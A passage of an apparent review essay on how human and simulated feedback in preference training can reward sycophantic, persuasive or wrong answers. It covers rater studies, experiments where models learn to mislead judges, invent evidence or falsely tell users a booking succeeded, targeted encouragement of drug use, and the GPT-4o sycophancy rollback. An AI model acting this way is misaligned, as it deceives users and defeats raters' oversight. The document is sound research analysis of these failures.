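To address this problem, Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and in either complex or simple language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of these texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers, and the gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than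 in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Better answers may sound more confident, so this correlation doesn't show that a confident tone raises the score. The result on missed errors is stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the tone, although they acknowledge that their own error checks were not strictly unbiased.

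Asking raters about accuracy separately may not solve the problem. As an attention check, some pairs included an answer to a different prompt. Raters marked these answers as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters first form a general impression, which then influences how they judge each error.

In a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. These figures alone don't show that anyone preferred a faulty answer, because the preferred answers could all have been among the 48% without errors.

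### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward an answer for agreeing with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, then looked for a cause in the preference labels. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and how well each answer matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

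No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness. If each of these two features had the full 6-point effect, raters would split evenly between a more truthful answer and one that agreed more with the user. One more feature of the same strength in favour of the agreeing answer would let it win 56% of the time. GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, so the analysis does not capture any error that GPT-4 missed.

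Sharma and colleagues also compared convincing, well-written answers that confirmed a user's mistaken belief with answers that corrected it. People tended to prefer the truthful answer, but they chose the sycophantic one "a non-negligible fraction of the time". Preference models showed the same pattern. Stronger selection of answers with the preference model behind Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Adding an explicit request for truthfulness to the dialogue given to the preference model led to more truthful answers, so the model could distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

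Agreeing with a user is only a fault when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge how far an answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. The model's judgements matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test examples. For three datasets, the table shows the share of preferred answers that were more validating than their rivals and the share that were less validating. The last three columns give the difference between these shares, in percentage points, for all claims and for two kinds of claim.

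| Dataset | More validating | Equal | Less validating | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public dataset | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When the two answers differed, raters preferred the more validating one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. They also report that, across four datasets, Cheng and colleagues found significantly more social sycophancy (which includes flattering people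 or endorsing their conduct) in preferred answers than in rejected ones, though the differences were small.

Chatbot Arena is the only dataset whose raters favoured validation most strongly when the user's moral claim was wrong. These raters are real users voting on answers to their own questions, while the crowdworkers behind Anthropic's dataset were asked to choose as if they had written the request. This result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people are more likely to reward agreement with their own mistaken beliefs. But the datasets also differ in their topics, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

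If most user claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model can fit the labels by learning that agreement is good in general, even if raters rewarded agreement only when the user was right. This is another example of the coverage problem, because the dataset has few cases where the user is wrong.

### Asking for truth and choosing errors

People say they care about truth. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people wrote when asked how an AI model should always behave. The answers came from PRISM, a public dataset that pairs a survey with the same people's conversations with language models. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and the next most common value was at 23%. The survey invited brief answers, so a person who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

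Participants also meant different things by truth. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted unpopular views without "political correctness". Many asked the model to admit when it was uncertain, although the cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment received the lowest quality scores.

To compare these requests with behaviour, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations. Only 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. The errors were mostly plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles by real writers. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. This shows that people who would be expected to want accurate answers sometimes reward inaccurate ones, but two cases are too few to estimate how often.

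### Whether a settled preference exists

All of these studies treat a choice as evidence of something the rater values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on decades of survey research. People often answer questions they have no opinion about, and survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a small change of wording can change the answer.

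In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% to be preferences constructed on the spot. These percentages apply only to inconsistent ratings, and the classification depended on the researchers' view of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

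Ratings were more stable in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. About 71% of the pairs of ratings differed by 15 points or less, and 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The comparison used only three pairs of requests, so the percentages may not hold for other topics.

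The paper's abstract and main text both report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. However, the ratings were harm scores for single prompts, not preference labels, and the majorities came from simulations that repeatedly drew five raters. The appendix reports that the majority judgement changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. It doesn't explain how either number leads to 18.6%.

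The measure of inconsistency compares the spread of a rater's scores within one theme, such as privacy, with the spread across random sets of the same rater's scores, so someone who sensibly rates mild privacy requests low and serious ones high could count as inconsistent. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the choice of raters matters. The filtering result does not show that the excluded raters lacked real opinions, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce better reward models.

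In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters remember and stand by their choices. Fifty people on Prolific chose the better answer from each of a series of pairs and explained each choice on the next page. In 200 trials, four per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of these trials. One participant had compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

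This result is weaker evidence against settled preferences than it looks. The page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember unfamiliar text to notice the swap, and paid participants may prefer not to complain. Some explanations described the original choice instead of the swapped one, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swap. Wu also found that participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time. If each pair had one better answer, and both sets of raters were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, that agreement rate would mean each set was right about 67% of the time.

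Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress, for example from labelling distressing material, could also change what raters reward. If stress pushed most raters in the same direction, collecting more labels would not remove the effect. The paper offers testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no evidence that the effect occurs. Testing for it in real labels would require records of raters' working hours and earlier tasks, which developers rarely publish.

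### Three explanations of a mistaken label

A rater who prefers the wrong Python code may not have noticed that it loses the order of the list. They may have noticed but cared more about the clear explanation. Or they may have had no settled view and picked an answer because the task required a choice. The label is the same in each case, but better information would help only the first rater. The second needs a way to report competing priorities, and the third's label may not be worth using.

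Several experimental designs could separate these explanations. The table shows what each would predict for a rater who chose the wrong answer.

| Test | Did not notice the error | Noticed it but cared more about something else | Had no settled view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair again later, with the order of the answers reversed | Usually makes the same choice | Usually makes the same choice | Often changes their choice |
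| Point out the error and ask again | Usually switches to the correct answer | Usually keeps the wrong answer | May do either |
| Give both answers the same style and layout | Chooses about evenly | Usually chooses the correct answer | Chooses about evenly |

No single test is enough. Showing a rater the same pair again can reveal that their view is unsettled, but a rater who missed an error once will probably miss it again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They warn that such checks can't detect raters who interpret the question differently. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" will look consistent.

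A study that points out the error to raters needs a control group, because some raters would change their choice anyway. Suppose that 70% of the people who chose the wrong Python code switch after seeing its output for an unsorted list, while 15% of a control group switch after seeing the pair again without the output. Seeing the output then accounts for about 55 of the 70 percentage points. The other 30% keep the wrong answer, but some of them may have no settled view and happen to make the same choice twice.

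Raters also have to believe the correction for it to affect their choice. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate answers as propaganda. Telling this person that an answer was wrong might not have changed their choice, even if they cared a lot about accuracy. Corrections to code are easier to believe because raters can see the output for themselves.

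The existing studies don't separate the three explanations. Hosking and colleagues asked different people to score quality and to mark errors, so we can't tell from their data whether someone who gave a high score had noticed the errors. Sharma and colleagues compared preferences for sycophantic and truthful answers, but a preference for the sycophantic answer is consistent with all three.

### When raters prefer the correct answer

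Raters do well when a failure is easy to see. In Hosking and colleagues' attention check, they scored the answer to the wrong prompt below the other answer more than 97% of the time. Their agreement on whether an answer was a refusal was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on factual errors was lower but still fairly good, at 0.64, though raters who agree can still make the same mistake.

Expertise helps raters spot errors when it covers the subject. One PRISM user who knew a lot about Italian comics kept questioning the model until they found that it was inventing facts. People with postgraduate or professional degrees were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness, but this doesn't show that they were better at recognising it. The researchers in Hosking and colleagues' study caught more errors than the crowdworkers did, but they also checked carefully and knew what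 they were studying, so the difference can't be attributed to expertise alone.

Checking facts can take far longer than a rater usually has. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale allowed up to 30 minutes for a single claim, and some of the false statistics they found also appeared in reputable sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Extra time would therefore help a rater less with such statistics than with the Python code.

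Better pay might encourage more careful checking, and Hosking and colleagues recommend a pool of trained raters with suitable incentives. They did not test this, and their study, like those by Ghafouri and colleagues and by Wu, did not randomly assign raters to different rates of pay or time limits. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the differences between raters. Developers therefore probably can't solve the problem by screening out a few careless people.

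## Training experiments: do models learn to convince rather than to be right

Raters sometimes prefer a wrong answer, but this alone doesn't show that training on their judgements makes a model better at producing such answers. Testing that requires training a model, measuring its accuracy, and separately having people judge its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found that people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after training, although its accuracy barely changed. Critics who later examined the code argue that in two of the three experiments, the reward model could not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

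### Judging answers against the clock

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, drawn from the QuALITY dataset, the model answers a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and writing an argument for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct option. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS benchmark. Each problem has 34 tests on average, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of them.

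Each of the three experiments used a different reward. Only one used ordinary preference labels, with a reward model trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena. Another reward model for the reading task was trained on people's ratings of single answers and the arguments for them. The programming experiment had no learned reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

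The human study took 150 hours. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions, without knowing which answers came from before training and which from after. They were paid more for correct judgements.

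| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Preference labels | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading | Ratings of single answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | Two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's headline increases of 24% and 18% in wrong answers accepted are percentage points. The rates rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 29.6% to 47.9%, relative increases of about 60%. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain why the later errors were more convincing. When the reward came from ratings of single answers, people judged wrongly 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

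The judges put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. Those checking programs spent slightly longer on it (558 seconds on average, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the model's arguments for wrong options were more consistent, and people found the invented evidence more convincing. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the judges' tests. One passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

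An automatic detector did no better. In earlier work, a classifier that reads a model's internal state had almost perfectly recognised faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. A similar classifier did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from this experiment.

When Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness, accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than in the main experiments. The training method could therefore make the models more accurate, which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the original result.

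### A reward model without the passage

Three researchers who had hoped to build on this work ran the code for the reading task and found two problems. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens of the passage, about a tenth of the average length.

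The critics gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each passage and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not. It picked the correct option from the full passage at least 92% of the time, so it is a reasonable but imperfect judge. When the critics repeated the original training, the resulting model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions, A in some runs and B in others. A model that usually can't work out the answer does no worse by choosing the same letter nearly every time, as long as it argues well.

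In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. This might have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read, though the critics would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the result.

The critics then corrected the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes by giving the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. Llama 2, the model in the original study, can't process passages of that length, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts to require the model to reason before choosing an option, and they instructed the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

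To separate the effects of these changes, the critics kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the large gain depended on having the full passage. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means the newer model, the new prompts or both were enough to remove the decline. The critics, who had a tight academic budget, didn't test those two changes separately. Each run used eight high-end graphics processors for about three days.

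The critics conclude from this test that reward hacking had already disappeared, meaning that the reward no longer went up while accuracy went down. But the original finding was that people approved of more answers while accuracy stayed about the same, and a model whose accuracy stays near chance could still show that pattern. Only a study with human judges could detect it, and the critics didn't run one. Without such a study, nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong in the corrected experiment had become more convincing. The critics also reran only one of the three experiments.

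The original team replied that the limits were deliberate. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. They added that training software commonly shortens long inputs. They also argued that the behaviour was unintended, because nothing in the prompts, the example answers or the reward explicitly called for deceiving people.

This reply is only partly convincing. A rater with three minutes can look up a quotation, as the judges in the human study could, but a reward model without the passage can't check anything. The people whose ratings trained the second reward model had no time limit, and the critics note that the judges in the research that produced those ratings had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The main text of the paper doesn't mention that the reward model lacked the passage. A table in the appendix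 omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model in training, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

### Whether the reward could favour truth

The dispute is about whether the reward could have favoured correct answers at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a base policy's answers are correct, and that 20% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones are persuasive. A persuasive answer gets 0.5 more reward than an unpersuasive one, and β is 4. If correctness adds no reward, half the answers are still wrong after training, and the share that are both wrong and persuasive rises from 10% to 32%. If correctness also adds 0.5, and the model can work out the correct answers, only 12% of its answers are wrong after training, and 8% are both wrong and persuasive.

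In both cases, however, 65% of the wrong answers are persuasive, up from 20%. A single training run could therefore produce both the accuracy gain the critics measured and the more convincing errors Wen and colleagues measured.

The reading experiments show what can happen when training doesn't reward correctness. The wrong answers became more convincing even to people who had the passage, so the model had learned more than how to exploit a quirk of the reward model. But these experiments don't show that ordinary preference training fails to reward correctness. The critics' rerun suggests that a reward model trained on ordinary votes can make a model more accurate if both models have the material needed to check an answer.

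The programming experiment is less open to the objection because its reward carried some information about correctness. Any program that failed either of the two easy tests was certainly wrong. People still accepted 18 percentage points more of the wrong programs after training. But the reward was based on passing two tests rather than on preference labels, so this result is evidence about raters who check only the easy cases, not about the label format.

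### An assistant that knows more than the customer

In the reading task, the model usually lacked the information it needed to be right. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping assistant that had much more of it. The assistant helps a customer who wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, choose among three products. It has a table of each product's features, but the customer can see at most the price. An AI model playing the customer supplied the 10,000 pairwise preference labels used for the reward. For each label, this simulated customer compared two conversations with the assistant before finding out whether the chosen product had the feature.

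During training, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the value of their purchases fell. The average value ended below zero, the score for buying nothing. In another version, the simulated customers learned how the purchase had turned out before comparing the conversations, and the value of purchases rose during training and ended above zero. Both versions used the same kind of binary label, so the difference came from what the customers knew when they compared the conversations.

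The assistants had trained only on shopping conversations, but those trained on immediate feedback also did worse than the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then examined what such assistants told customers. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. The researchers edited the table so that the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. When the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed it was present in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When there was no entry, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

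Training did not seem to confuse the model about the products. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs by asking it a separate multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave to each option. Training changed these estimates less than it changed the model's claims. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the estimated belief and the claim, so it is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are uncorrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. However, a multiple-choice answer is also an output, and it may not show what the model relied on when it answered the customer.

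Some of the misleading answers contained nothing false, so a rater who checked every sentence for factual errors would miss them. For example, an assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. Liang and colleagues estimated how much such statements harmed the customer, on a scale where a product without the wanted feature scores −1 and the cheapest suitable product scores 1. Their estimate nearly doubled with training, from 0.49 to 0.89.

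These experiments come closer than the reading task to a choice between "look right to me" and "be right", because the assistant often had the facts and misreported them. But the simulated customer couldn't check claims about features before giving the label, so again the reward couldn't directly favour truth. Real customers might also be more suspicious of a shop assistant than an AI model playing a customer is.

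### When the model can tell who is judging

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a different reward, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by AI models. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and it soon learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. This is the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe, in which a user's false belief raises the reward.

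In other settings, the user could see everything that mattered. Some simulated users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up when the assistant provided it. These ratings accurately reflected what the users wanted to hear. More information about the answer might not have changed the ratings, so this is a different problem from raters missing errors.

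Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of this kind, the assistant learned to give it to them while behaving properly with everyone else. Feedback from the other 98% didn't prevent this, because the conversation contained clues about which kind of user was asking. The covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues helps explain the result: it applies to each prompt separately, so a reward gap on a few prompts can change behaviour on those prompts alone. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are less likely to be targeted in this way, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can learn only what works on average across raters.

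Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase after this training. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety data, but it didn't help much even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the data, with mixed results. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead.

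Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they don't claim that their simulated ratings represent users in general. Their experiment shows what a small group of users could teach a model, but not how many real users give such ratings. The critics of the reading experiment, one of whom helped lead the Williams study, accept that user ratings create an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that it provides much evidence about training on the judgements of paid raters.

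### Training for persuasion itself

Two papers from October 2026 describe models trained explicitly to persuade, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary preference labels. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a small Llama model. The first was trained on conspiracy websites, the second was also trained on persuasive arguments, and the third had preference training as well. In each preference pair, the preferred argument was the one that had changed readers' minds more, rather than the one a rater thought better.

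The study's 835 participants gave their views on ten political issues before and after reading a short text on each. Texts from the second version changed people's views 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from the first. Preference training added 0.03, which is not statistically significant. But with about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so the effect could still be large enough to matter. The preference pairs also came from the same dataset as the persuasive arguments, and may have contained little that the model hadn't already learned.

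In an experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4 had instructions to persuade and information about each reader, but its texts changed views no more than a neutral text did. The experiment didn't measure whether the persuasive texts were accurate. Dalmiere and colleagues also describe a much larger study, with 76,977 participants and 19 models, in which post-training and prompting affected persuasion far more than model size did.

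*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) counted invented claims. Its model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and an AI model plays the juror. The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence, which makes inventions easier to identify. The prosecutor's reward is almost entirely the change in the juror's stated belief in conviction, on a scale from 0 to 1, over three exchanges.

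Training raised a sceptical juror's average change in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in belief, so the prosecutor could have earned reward honestly. But the reward didn't depend on whether logic or invented evidence had convinced the juror.

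Training also made the models worse at recognising evidence they had invented, whereas the shopping assistant's estimated beliefs changed less than its claims. Wei and colleagues therefore used persuasion training to also teach the models to recognise invented evidence. The models became almost perfect at this but used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before.

Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each such tactic worked better. Combined with written guidance on acceptable tactics, the penalty reduced their number by about 55%, but the prosecutor also ended up much less persuasive than without it. The same AI model played the juror, decided when to apply the penalty and counted the tactics afterwards, so part of the measured reduction may be due to tactics it failed to recognise.

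## What happened in deployed products

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy partly to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

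The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.4 points. The flattering answer is then 0.6 points behind after one change, 0.2 behind after two and 0.2 ahead after all three. If the base policy flatters users in 20% of its answers and β is 5, the share of flattering answers after training is about 1% with one change, 8% with two and 40% with all three. Shapira and colleagues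 describe this amplification, and testing each change separately would have missed it.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, although some of them were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

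The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and it had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the same preference then helps it do well in the test. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on what users had rewarded. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

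OpenAI presents its causal explanation as an "early assessment", saying that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI has not reported training the same model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested its explanation directly. The rollback doesn't test it either, because it reversed all the changes at once. Outsiders can't run the experiment because they don't have the ratings or the weights that OpenAI gave to its reward signals.

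OpenAI's two accounts also differ on how new the use of thumbs ratings was. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says OpenAI's models already learned from these ratings and that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. The second says the update introduced them as an additional reward signal. Both can be true if OpenAI had used the ratings in some other way for earlier models, such as to select training examples, but it doesn't explain. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI was using the ratings for the first time, and called including thumbs-up data at all "risky".

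### A live test of training on user reactions

Meta has published a controlled comparison, which the GPT-4o episode lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI chatbot user would react to a message with a heart. They trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in the weight given to this reward. All three also received the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, from reward models trained on paid annotators' judgements. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

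| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes arose because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, so training reinforced goodbyes. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, for example to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their tone became more cheerful. Answer length hardly changed, so it can't explain the extra hearts.

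Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the 28% increase raises the rate to roughly 1.28 per thousand. The result for the 0.1 weight is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the score. But the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary, so if they calculated that percentage from raw scores, it doesn't show how much less helpful the answers were.

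The experiment varied only the weight on user reactions, so it shows that training on those reactions changed a real product. Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model agreed with users' false beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show that the reactions made it sycophantic in the sense used here.

### Users and paid raters

Users who rate an answer are judging a reply to their own question, which may contain a mistaken belief they hold, and they choose whether to give feedback at all. Paid raters have instructions, usually compare two answers, and have no personal stake in the conversation. Han and colleagues argue that the guidelines written for raters may not reflect what ordinary users care about. This is a fair point, because users know what they wanted from the answer. But users are also the people the model is flattering, and Williams and colleagues found with simulated users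 that a model can learn to tell from a conversation which users will reward flattery.

Some later work at Meta went back to using the preferences of trained, paid raters as the main reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team also trained models to predict whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but judged these unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. One reason was that users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the predictor favoured wordy answers over questions. Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. In addition, the predictors could become more accurate by recognising the topic, since romantic role-play and image requests attract very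 different ratios of positive to negative ratings. The team therefore used the predictors only as an extra score when selecting example answers for supervised fine-tuning.

Paid raters did not prevent overoptimisation. In the twelfth generation, the reward model preferred the new model's answers to the previous model's on 70.7% of prompts taken from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of internal prompts. In the live test, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim to keep the new model's win rate below 65%, and treat a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts as a warning.

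They also found a source of bias outside the labels. They removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emoji use. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, but someone who saw only the finished product might easily have blamed the raters.

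Instructions also determine what paid raters reward. The annotators for these characters ranked answers by how engaging they were, and the share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 generations. That may suit an entertainment product, but it gives little reason to expect more accurate answers.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes another way to use user behaviour, with a reward model that predicts several behaviours over several time periods instead of a single positive reaction. If training starts to exploit one of these behaviours, developers can see which one and penalise it. This could distinguish an answer that gets a heart reaction from one that brings the user back later, although users may also come back for flattery.

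### Public votes and the Llama 4 dispute

On Chatbot Arena, members of the public submit a prompt to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to these preference labels, which gives each AI model a single score, and ranks the AI models by score. Developers advertise the results.

In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a second-place ranking on the Arena. The ranking belonged to "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a different version from the one Meta released. LMArena, which runs the site, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that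 Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, but had not said that the result didn't apply to the public model.

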